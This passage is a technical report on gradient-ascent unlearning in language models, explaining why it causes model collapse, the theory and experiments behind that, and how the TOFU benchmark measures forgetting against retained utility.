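# Gradient-ascent unlearning: model collapse and the trade-off between forgetting and retained ability

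## What is gradient-ascent unlearning, and what would success look like?

Machine unlearning tries to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or working knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) recounts that most early work responded to privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Requests to delete data are hard to honour in large language models because what a model learned from a text is spread across millions or billions of numerical weights, not stored in a file that a company could delete. The model also uses those same weights for everything else it does.

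Gradient-ascent unlearning is the simplest way to change those weights directly. It repeats the training that taught the model a text, but with the sign of each update reversed, so that the model gets worse at predicting that text. Too much of this wrecks the model, so a low score on the unwanted text can mean either that the model has forgotten that text or that the whole model is broken.

### Reversing the training step

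A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that in fact came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the text continues with "Lisbon" and the model gave "Lisbon" a probability of 0.8, the loss on that token is 0.22; at a probability of 0.08 it is 2.53, and at 0.0001 it is 9.21. Over a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the losses add up:

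$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

The gradient of this loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Gradient ascent adds this multiple instead, using the gradient computed on the text that the model should forget.

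Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the method as a quantity to minimise:

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_F}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

$D_F$ is the set of examples to forget, $x$ is a prompt or question, and $y$ is its answer. The expression is the average log probability of the forget answers, so lowering it raises the prediction loss on them. Some papers instead maximise the ordinary loss, which gives the same update. Papers also differ in which tokens they count. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on biographies of invented authors, computes the loss over answer tokens only and divides by the length of the answer.

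The reasoning behind the method is that gradient descent on the forget examples put the knowledge in, so ascent on the same examples should roughly take it out. Zhang and colleagues describe this as approximately reverting the earlier optimisation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, denies that ascent is an inverse of training at all, because the result of training depends on the path taken. Retracing that path would mean undoing each step in reverse order, at the weights where training took it. Ascent starts instead from the finished weights, after many later steps on other text. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also points out that the loss grows without limit as the probability of the right answer approaches zero, so the formula doesn't show when the model has forgotten enough, and the experimenter has to choose a stopping point.

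### The model that never saw the data

Let $D$ be all the training data. The forget set, $D_F$, holds the training examples, or the body of knowledge, that the model should lose. The retain set holds examples on which the model should keep its performance; strictly, it is everything in $D$ outside the forget set. The standard target for unlearning is the retrained reference, a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. The *MUSE* benchmark (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines exact unlearning as producing a model that behaves identically to this reference.

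Retraining without the forget set is the ideal because that data never influences the new weights, but it takes a great deal of computation. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, estimated that pretraining a model of 2.7 billion weights takes about 4.9 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly four million times the 1.1 × 10¹⁵ needed to unlearn 32 short passages by gradient ascent. Models of that size are small by present standards, and requests arrive one after another. Lee and colleagues note that the GDPR gives a company 30 days to meet each one. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) still calls exact unlearning intractable at scale. Researchers can produce a retrained model for comparison mainly in experiments like TOFU, where the forget set enters during a short fine-tuning stage and repeating that stage without it takes little computation.

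On passages absent from its training data, the largest model that Jang and colleagues tested still predicted the correct next token 34% of the time, because much of any text is predictable from grammar and context. The target score on the forget set is therefore that of the reference model, which was not trained on that set, and zero may be well below it. Pushing the score below the reference's is over-unlearning. The reference score can also vary. Maini and colleagues observe that two models trained on the same retain data from different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the forget answers, so they compare whole distributions of scores.

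### Matching a reference or removing a capability

The retrained reference suits privacy and copyright cases because the person who asks for deletion wants the model to be as it would have been without their data. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", points out that this standard can also require the model to lose general skills. If a set of novels taught the model part of its skill at writing dialogue, and a model retrained without them lacks that part, then a faithfully unlearned model must lose it too. A method that makes the model forget the novels but keep the skill may be very useful, but under this definition it is editing or suppression rather than unlearning.

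Developers who want to remove hazardous knowledge have a different goal. They have a sample of texts or questions about, say, dangerous virology, and they want to remove the whole capability, including what the model learned from documents nobody has listed. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* proposes using "untraining" for removing the influence of specific examples and "unlearning" for removing the wider body of knowledge or behaviour the examples come from. This report follows most of the literature in using "unlearning" for both. For the wider goal, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes an ideal "oracle" model, trained on the original data with everything directly related to the capability perfectly filtered out. No such oracle normally exists for a large commercial model. To build one, someone would have to decide which of billions of documents count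 as related, then pay for pretraining again.

The same model can meet one of the two aims and fail the other. Suppose its loss on the forget set is far higher than a retrained model's would be. For a privacy request this is a failure, because the abnormal loss reveals that the text was once in the training data. For hazardous knowledge it may be harmless, provided that the model's other abilities survive and nobody can recover the knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey, sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or only to suppress its expression, and classifies gradient ascent as a removal method. This classification is based on intent, so what a given run of ascent achieves still has to be tested.

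### Two early experiments that disagreed

The first evidence on language models looked encouraging. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models pretrained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. They drew 32 passages of 200 tokens each from a public list of 15,000 training passages that are fairly easy to extract, and ran gradient ascent on all 32 together. They repeated the experiment with five random draws.

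They stopped training once two scores, extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy, had both fallen below the model's averages on 10,000 passages it had never seen. To measure extraction likelihood, they gave the model openings of varying length from a passage and measured how many ten-token runs in its continuation also occurred in the true remainder. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens in the passage that the model predicts correctly. They used this stopping rule in place of a comparison with a retrained reference model, which they did not build. The scores before and after unlearning were as follows.

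| GPT-Neo size | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorisation accuracy (%) | Nine-benchmark accuracy (%) | Dialogue score (F1) | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 38.3 → 1,986 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 18.6 → 26.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 16.2 → 21.1 |

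For the largest model, the results on the benchmarks and on dialogue support the claim of little or no loss in ability. But perplexity, shown in the last column, rose at every model size. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. In the smallest model it rose about fiftyfold, while benchmark accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Jang and colleagues suggest that ascent flattens the model's probabilities without much changing which token ranks first. That is plausible for the larger models, but several of the nine benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which guessing earns 50%, so their average cannot fall very far however badly the model is damaged.

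Two months later, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) reported a much worse result in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They wanted to stop GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, from producing toxic text, and used gradient ascent as a baseline for their own method. The forget set was the comments with a toxicity rating above 0.8 in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. After ascent, a classifier found no toxic outputs among a thousand samples, down from 4.8%. But perplexity on ordinary WikiText prose rose from 16.4 to more than 10¹⁰. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of about 50,000. The ascended model did far worse than that because it gave extremely small probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

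Their own method avoided such damage. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the toxic comments, measured how the weights had changed, and moved the original weights in the opposite direction. Toxic outputs fell to 0.8%, and perplexity rose only to 16.9.

Lee and colleagues later presented the two papers as mixed results, describing the first as a success on Enron emails. That paper's main runs used sixteen kinds of text, though, and the emails appeared in a separate comparison. There, forgetting eight emails lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points, while forgetting eight patent passages lowered it by 4.5. The content of the forget set therefore matters, but the larger difference between the papers is probably how much ascent each team applied.

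Jang and colleagues processed all 32 passages in a single batch, so each pass over the data was one update of the weights. Their largest model met the stopping rule after about eleven updates. Ilharco and colleagues describe no stopping rule tied to forgetting. They kept the settings of ordinary fine-tuning, with five passes in batches of 32. They do not give the number of comments, but any set larger than about 70 would mean more than eleven updates. Their learning rate was a fifth of Jang's, but that would tend to make each update smaller. The models also differed, so comparing the two papers cannot isolate a cause.

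Experiments within a single paper are more informative because they change one thing at a time. When Jang and colleagues raised the number of passages forgotten at once from 32 to 128, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average ended between 50.2% and 34.8%, depending on which passages were drawn. In the worst run, accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped from 62.2% to 0.4%. Splitting the 128 passages into four groups and forgetting them in turn avoided nearly all of the damage. Higher learning rates made the model forget faster but did more damage. Ascent also ruined the image classifiers that Ilharco and colleagues tested, by moving the weights much too far in a useful direction. Averaging the ruined weights with the original ones restored much of the lost accuracy and gave a better balance of forgetting and ability than their own method.

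### Why a forget score is not enough

The 0.0% toxicity figure was accurate, but on its own it would have looked like the best result in the paper. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer wants a model to forget a violinist called Ilse Varga, and tests it with 20 questions about her and 20 about other musicians. The original model answers 19 and 18 of them correctly, respectively. After one unlearning method, the model gives plausible but wrong answers about Varga and still gets 18 of the other questions right. After a second method, it responds to every question with "of of running the of". Both models score 0 out of 20 on Varga, so the forget score alone can't distinguish them. A stricter pass mark would not help, because a model that outputs only nonsense will get every question about Varga wrong.

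A retrained reference model might well score 2 out of 20, because the surname suggests Hungary and most concert violinists attended a conservatory. By that measure, both models have overshot. The second model's damage is obvious from its answers about other musicians, as it would be for a model that replied "I don't know" to everything. Zhang and colleagues use that case to make the same point. The questions about other musicians are less conclusive when the damage is partial. If a third model scores 0 on Varga and 11 on the others, it may have lost some of the 19 Varga answers because the method targeted them and the rest because it got worse at answering questions about musicians. The two scores don't show how many it lost for each reason.

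## Why does gradient ascent damage the whole model?

Gradient ascent harms unrelated abilities for two reasons. First, its objective has no stopping point, so the updates stay nearly as strong even after the model has become very unlikely to produce the answers it is meant to forget. Second, the updates change weights that the model also uses to predict all other text. Researchers call the resulting loss of general ability "collapse", and it usually comes with repetitive or meaningless output.

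### A push that does not fade

For each position in a text, a language model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

and the log probability of the correct token $y$ is $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Its derivatives are

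$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

Ordinary training raises $\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. It pushes the correct token's logit up with strength $1 - p_y$ and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. Once $p_y$ reaches 0.99, the upward push is only 0.01, so training slows down by itself.

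Gradient ascent reverses the direction of each gradient but keeps its size. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.90, the downward push on that token's logit is 0.10. At a probability of 0.50 the push is 0.50, and at 0.01 it is 0.99. The push therefore grows as the model forgets, and it is strongest on tokens the model has already stopped predicting.

The unbounded loss never levels off, because each halving of the correct token's probability adds another 0.69 to the loss, however small the probability already is. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, a study of why forgotten material returns so easily, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) state formally that the ascent objective has no stationary point, meaning no setting of the weights makes the gradient zero and stops the updates. They also note that the gradient with respect to the logits can never be longer than $\sqrt{2}$ for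 one token, so the push on the logits rises to a limit and stays there.

### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so other tokens gain whatever probability the correct token loses. The derivatives above determine which tokens gain. In a made-up example, a model completes "The capital of Portugal is" with one of four tokens, and each ascent step changes the logits directly by the amounts just derived.

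| Step | Lisbon | Porto | Madrid | the | Downward push on "Lisbon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.422 | 0.437 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.820 | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.972 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.998 |

"Porto" starts twice as likely as "Madrid" and ends 45 times as likely. Ascent raises each wrong token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely wrong token gains fastest, and it gains faster as its probability rises. By step 12, making "Lisbon" less likely serves no further purpose, but each additional step would still divide its probability by about seven and widen the logit gap between "Porto" and "Lisbon" by about two.

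This process does not select a sensible replacement for the forgotten answer. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls the same redistribution a "squeezing effect" and notes that the probability may move to paraphrases of the forgotten answer. If the runner-up in the example were "Lisboa", the model would still reveal the capital. At the other extreme, the probability moves to a token with no meaning in context. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, define collapse as the state in which a single token has a probability close to one in almost every context, so the model repeats itself whatever the prompt.

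### How the change reaches other texts

The example so far covers one context, and it adjusts the logits directly. Real ascent adjusts weights, and a weight takes part in many contexts. The last layer of the network is the easiest place to follow this. There the model holds a vector $w_v$ for each token, summarises the context as a vector $h$, and computes the logit as the inner product $z_v = w_v \cdot h$. One plain ascent step on a forget token $y$ makes these changes:

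$$w_y \leftarrow w_y - \eta(1-p_y)\,h, \qquad w_v \leftarrow w_v + \eta\, p_v\, h \quad (v \neq y)$$

In another context with summary vector $h'$, this change alone shifts the logit for $y$ by $-\eta(1-p_y)\,(h \cdot h')$. The shift is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. "The capital of Spain is" would have a vector close to that of the sentence about Portugal, so most of the change carries over. "Lisbon" becomes less likely there too, which is harmless, but the wrong answer "Porto" becomes more likely.

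More distant contexts also have overlapping vectors, because they must encode some of the same information, such as the language of the text or that a question has just ended and an answer should begin. Over many forget examples, the fact-specific parts of $h$ point in different directions, while the shared parts recur and their effects accumulate. This is probably why gradient ascent on a narrow set of biographies can leave a model unable to write sentences. The gradient also updates the earlier layers that compute $h$, so $h$ changes along with the vectors applied to it.

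Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured this interference during real ascent runs. Their quantity, the gradient effect or G-effect, is an inner product of two gradients:

$$e = \nabla_\theta R(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta L_{GA}(\theta)$$

$L_{GA}$ is the ascent objective on the forget set, and $R$ is the ordinary prediction loss on whichever data the experimenter chooses to evaluate. A small plain-gradient step on $L_{GA}$ changes $R$ by about $-\eta e$, so a negative $e$ means that the step makes the model worse on those data. On the forget set, $e$ is negative because the two gradients are exact opposites. On retained data, $e$ could have either sign. A positive value would mean that forgetting one text helps with the others, and zero would mean no interference.

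Wang and colleagues computed the G-effect on both the forget set and retained data while Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, was trained to forget 5% of the TOFU authors over five passes through the data, or about 60 updates. On the forget set, the value fell from near zero to about −350,000. On retained data, it was also negative and followed the same course at a similar scale. Most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40. Both values then returned towards zero. Because the G-effect measures the change caused by each step, this means that later steps did little further damage, not that the model had recovered.

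The effect was largest in the first eleven layers and much smaller in the middle and upper ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as damage to general knowledge, which earlier research places in the lower layers. The measurement alone supports only the weaker claim that changes to those layers account for most of the change in loss. The output layer differed from the rest in that its values were large and did not settle. Wang and colleagues suggest that this layer was only scaling up its outputs, which would fit the invented example, where every step after the twelfth only widens an existing gap.

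One explanation for the runaway writes the gradient as $\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p} \nabla_\theta p$ and attributes excessive unlearning mainly to the factor $1/p$, called "inverse confidence", which grows without limit as $p$ falls. The softmax keeps this factor from making the gradient explode, because the derivative of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, and multiplying that by $1/p$ gives $1-p$. At $p = 0.01$, for example, $1/p$ is 100, but it multiplies 0.0099, and the product is 0.99. Forgotten tokens therefore continue to receive close to the maximum push, but that push does not grow without limit.

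A test in the same paper supports that reading. Wang and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution by a power of its probability, so that a token contributes little once the model has forgotten it. The harm to retained data then became considerably smaller than the effect on the forget set. They describe the change as a kind of early stopping, and report that even unmodified ascent can cause more forgetting than harm when the experimenter limits how far it goes. The G-effect is limited here because it describes a small step along the raw gradient, and the optimisers used for language models take a different step.

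### What the 2024 theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues turned the observation that the push does not fade into a theorem about speed. They considered logistic regression, a model with a single layer and two possible labels, which predicts label 1 with probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x \cdot \theta)$ for an input vector $x$. The model runs gradient ascent on $n$ forget examples, using plain gradient steps of fixed size $\eta$. The theorem assumes that:

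- the forget examples do not outnumber the model's weights, and their input vectors are linearly independent;
- the starting weights have limited length, and the length of every input lies between two positive bounds;
- the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, with no inner product larger than a constant divided by $n$.

Under these conditions there are constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that after $t$ steps

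$$C_1 \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \lVert \theta^{(t)} - \theta^{(0)} \rVert_{X^\top X} \;\le\; C_2 \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proof works by induction. For every forget example, $1-p$ begins above some positive constant because the starting weights are limited in size. The updates for the other examples can cancel at most half the effect of each example's own update, because the inputs are nearly perpendicular. Every step therefore lowers every $p$, which raises $1-p$, so the same lower bound holds at the next step. Zhang and colleagues propose a bounded loss as a remedy and prove that, under it, the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They argue that some movement away from the trained weights is probably unavoidable if the aim is to undo training, but they object to how fast ascent moves.

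The subscripted distance in the theorem, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i \cdot (\theta^{(t)} - \theta^{(0)}))^2}$, measures how far the logits on the forget examples have moved, not the ordinary distance between two sets of weights. The theorem therefore proves that ascent diverges on the forget set. It includes no retained data, so it does not prove that anything else suffers. In this model, an input perpendicular to all the forget inputs would keep exactly the same prediction even after a million steps. Collapse requires overlap between texts as well as divergence, and the theorem does not cover that overlap.

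Logistic regression also has fixed inputs, whereas a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes its own summary vectors, and ascent changes them. TOFU's questions about one author share a name and much of their phrasing, so their summary vectors are unlikely to be nearly perpendicular, and their pushes would tend to add up. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports a result closer to the practical case: Garg and colleagues have proved that ascent drives the logits in a transformer's feedforward layers towards infinity and makes weights and gradients grow without bound. If the proof holds under realistic conditions, it would explain how a push that is strictly limited at the logits can still produce very large gradients in the weights.

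An experiment on artificial data goes somewhat beyond the theorem. Zhang and colleagues generated 200 forget examples and 1,000 retained ones, and trained a classifier with 128 adjustable weights, so the forget examples outnumbered the weights. They ran plain gradient steps, as in the theorem. Within 1,200 steps, ascent brought the model's predictions on the forget set very close to those of the retrained reference, while its predictions on the retain set moved further and further from the reference.

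### What AdamW changes

Language-model experiments rarely use plain gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues ran all their TOFU experiments with AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for every weight. It maintains a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of the squared gradient, and then applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

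where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and $\lambda$ sets a slight shrinkage of the weights. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold and the step stays the same. Zhang and colleagues mention this scale-invariance only in passing, while explaining why changing the weights of their loss terms does not change the effective learning rate. It also affects the account of collapse, in ways that follow from the formula and not from any comparison they ran.

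AdamW changes part of this account. Under plain ascent, the rise in the push from 0.10 to 0.99 would make the later steps about ten times larger than the early ones. AdamW removes most of that acceleration by making the early steps large too, since a weak gradient that keeps the same sign yields a step close to the full learning rate. Movement still grows in proportion to the number of steps, but for a different reason. Each weight can move by roughly $\eta$ at every update for as long as its gradient keeps the same sign, and only the learning-rate schedule slows it down.

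The imbalance between tokens also remains, because AdamW rescales the gradient for each weight only after the contributions of all tokens in the batch are summed. A token at probability 0.01 still contributes almost ten times as much to that sum as a token at 0.90. Forgotten tokens therefore disproportionately influence the direction of the step, even though they no longer increase its size.

The shrinkage term had a negligible effect on the divergence in these runs. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, it reduced each weight by one part in ten million per update.

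### The runs on TOFU

TOFU contains 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 invented authors. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all of them, then used gradient ascent to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They ran ten epochs, or passes over the forget set, in batches of 32. The learning rate rose to $10^{-5}$ over the first epoch and then declined steadily. They measured forget quality, which is high when the model's behaviour on the forget set is statistically hard to distinguish from the retrained reference's, and model utility, which summarises ability outside the forget set. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

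Forgetting 1% means removing two authors, or 40 question-answer pairs. A run is then only 10 to 20 updates, depending on how the code treats the eight pairs left over after each full batch. Forget quality peaked at the sixth update, then fell drastically along with model utility. If AdamW had its usual settings, no weight can have moved by much more than 0.00006 by the sixth update. Seven billion changes this small, with consistent signs, were enough to bring the model to that point.

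The larger tasks followed a similar course. When the team tried to remove 5% or 10% of the authors, forget quality peaked below 0.05, the level they treat as meaningful forgetting, and then fell to nearly zero. In the 5% run, model utility soon fell to zero. The model's predictions on questions about the real world quickly diverged from the original model's, and then its answers became gibberish.

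The retrained reference model answers questions about the missing authors in fluent English with wrong details. A model that produces strings of repeated words is as far from this behaviour as one that remembers everything. As with the artificial data, gradient ascent brings the model close to the reference and then moves it past, so forget quality falls as the model continues to forget.

Huang and colleagues provide evidence that the damage comes from reversing the sign of the loss, not just from the extra training. On TOFU, they added the forget loss to the retain loss in one set of runs and subtracted it in another, over a range of weightings. Subtracting it, which is ascent with a retain term, consistently lowered utility on real-world questions more and moved the model further from the original. Training remained stable when they added it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the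 model already knew the forget answers, so further descent on them produced only small gradients. But this imbalance is itself a result of the sign, since the gradients from ascent on known text don't fade as they do with descent.

Yin and colleagues show how severe the damage can be in an appendix from July 2026. They left plain gradient ascent out of their comparison of fourteen methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". At the checkpoint they evaluated, model utility was 0.000 and the output was noise. They also traced an ascent run on a model with one billion weights that another unlearning method had already processed. Within roughly ten updates, each on a single example, the loss on retained text climbed into the hundreds.

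Guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in that model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.8 per token. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a comparable result from Pang and colleagues, who found perplexity on the order of $10^{71}$, or an average loss of about 163 per token, after ascent on Harry Potter material. Like GPT-2 after ascent, these models do far worse than random guessing.

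Those numbers come from runs that went on too long, and milder runs do less damage. In the main results of Huang and colleagues, gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B lowers model utility only from 0.6346 to 0.6333. However, the forgetting was incomplete. Word overlap between the model's answers and the true ones on the forget set fell from 0.99 to 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the retrained reference model, and forget quality was only 0.014. Overlap on the retained authors had already fallen from 0.98 to 0.90. The same method therefore has a utility of 0.63 in one paper and zero in another. The papers used different models, so this is not a controlled comparison, but unlearning strength is the most likely reason for most of the difference.

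### Why early stopping is fragile

Zhang and colleagues say that gradient ascent often requires stopping at the peak in practice, but they found that the right moment to stop depends heavily on the task and follows no pattern they could discern. A stopping point that works for forgetting two authors therefore gives little guidance for forgetting another two.

The shape of the softmax makes it harder to choose when to stop. In the invented example, seven steps lowered the probability of "Lisbon" from 0.90 to 0.58, and the next five lowered it to 0.002. A developer watching the forget score therefore sees little progress at first and then almost all of it within a few steps. The fast drop also comes at different times for different tokens. A weakly known answer may be well past the reference level when a well-memorised one has hardly changed, but the developer has to choose a single stopping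 time for both.

The peak in forget quality is also hard to detect. The team evaluated the model after every update in the 1% task, but only once per epoch in the 5% and 10% tasks, or about every six and every twelve updates. If the peak in these larger tasks was as brief as in the 1% task, it could have fallen between two evaluations, so the reported maximum below 0.05 may understate the best forget quality those runs reached. Detecting the peak is harder still outside a benchmark, because measuring forget quality requires a retrained reference model. A developer without one has to rely on a substitute such as Jang and colleagues' comparison with unseen passages, which monitors only the forget set and so misses the damage elsewhere.

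### Has anyone proved that ascent must fail?

Ascent may have no right stopping point, which would make it the wrong tool for unlearning rather than just a difficult one to use. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (July 2026) credits Mavrothalassitis and colleagues with proving that ascent "systematically fails to achieve forgetting in overparameterized networks", meaning networks with more weights than they need to fit their training data. It adds that ascent raises the loss on the forget set while leaving the internal representations largely intact. The passage doesn't give the theorem's assumptions or its definition of forgetting, and whether the claim can be true depends on both.

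The claim is false as stated if forgetting means a higher loss on the forget set. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies to a model with at least as many weights as forget examples, and in such a model gradient ascent raises that loss without limit.

If forgetting instead means matching the retrained reference, ascent can sometimes achieve it. One example is logistic regression with more weights than examples and exactly perpendicular inputs, trained from zero by plain gradient descent on the summed loss. Each example adds a multiple of its own input vector to the weights, and no example affects another's multiple. The full model's weights are therefore the reference's weights plus $\alpha x_f$, where $x_f$ is the single forget input and $\alpha$ is some number. Ascent on that example subtracts multiples of $x_f$. When it has subtracted $\alpha x_f$ in total, the model is identical to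 the reference and gives the forgotten label a probability of one half, and any further step overshoots. So having more weights than examples is not enough to make ascent fail, at least in a one-layer model.

The result changes when the inputs overlap. If $x_f$ shares a direction with a retained input, training on both examples adds a different multiple of the retained input to the weights than training on the retained example alone would. Reaching the reference therefore also requires a correction along the retained input. Ascent on the forget example moves the weights only along $x_f$, so in general no stopping point reaches the reference. A proof that ascent fails when inputs overlap in this way would be consistent with the small case above, and it would matter in practice because passages of natural language always overlap to some degree.

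The survey's remark about internal representations concerns a third meaning of forgetting, which logistic regression cannot test because it has no hidden layers. Huang and colleagues prove that descent converges without collapse under conditions that include a loss with a lower bound, but their proof does not show whether ascent must collapse.

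## What does TOFU's plot of forgetting against utility measure?

TOFU scores an unlearned model on both utility and forgetting, so a method can't look good just by ruining the model. Model utility, on the horizontal axis, combines nine scores for questions that the model should still answer well. Forget quality, on the vertical axis, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the unlearned model and the retrained reference model favour true answers about the forgotten authors over false ones. A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models. The p-value also depends on the number of questions in the test, so a point's height doesn't measure how much the model has forgotten.

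### The invented authors

Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors so that a model could have learned about them from only one source. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author, 4,000 pairs in all. In an early batch of 50 authors, most were born in the 1970s, and most of the book titles contained words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". Such patterns could help a model answer the questions using what it learned in pretraining. The team therefore specified each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre, awards and parents' occupations in the prompt, and supplied title words from a catalogue of real books.

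TOFU then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, on the 4,000 pairs. To check that the models had learned the material, it used ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. This share rose from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi. The starting values are well above zero because an answer can reuse the wording of the question.

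The benchmark has three forget sets, which cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the invented authors (2, 10 and 20 authors, with 40, 200 and 400 questions). Each forget set has its own retrained reference model. Three other groups of questions test what the model has kept after unlearning. They cover the invented authors it should remember, real authors, and general world facts.

### The truth ratio

Forget quality starts from a number that Maini and colleagues call the truth ratio. For a question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five false answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ that follow the same sentence pattern. The truth ratio compares the probabilities that the model gives them:

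$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers don't score lower merely for being long.

One question is about the genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro. The paraphrased true answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the false answers replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance". Suppose a model trained on facts about her assigns a per-token probability of 0.60 to the true answer and an average of 0.30 to the false ones. Its truth ratio is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. A model never trained on those facts might assign 0.40 and 0.36, for a ratio of 0.9. The reference model's ratios differ from question to question,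 because some false answers sound more plausible than the truth to anyone who doesn't know it.

The denominator uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. If it used the original sentence, a model that had lost only the wording could appear to have forgotten the fact.

Later papers do not all compute the ratio the same way. *GUARD* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the false answers' probabilities, while TOFU uses the ordinary average. If one false answer has a per-token probability of 0.5 and the other four have 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.18 and the geometric mean is 0.14, so the same model gets a different ratio under each formula.

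### From truth ratios to forget quality

A model has one truth ratio for every forget question, and forget quality compares the whole collection with the reference's. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the reference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap between these two curves:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_U(x) - F_R(x) \right|$$

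A gap of 0.2 means that, at some cut-off, the shares of questions below it differ by 20 percentage points. The test then converts the gap into a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. With $n$ questions for each model, the rejection rule that Maini and colleagues give rearranges to

$$p \approx 2\exp(-nD^2)$$

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) states the same approximation. This p-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the unlearned model from the reference, which counts as a failure to forget.

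Forget quality is a p-value, so a high value means only that the test found no clear difference between the two distributions. A test with few questions often misses differences that exist. Forget quality therefore does not measure confidence that the distributions are the same, although Maini and colleagues describe it that way.

### Nine scores in one harmonic mean

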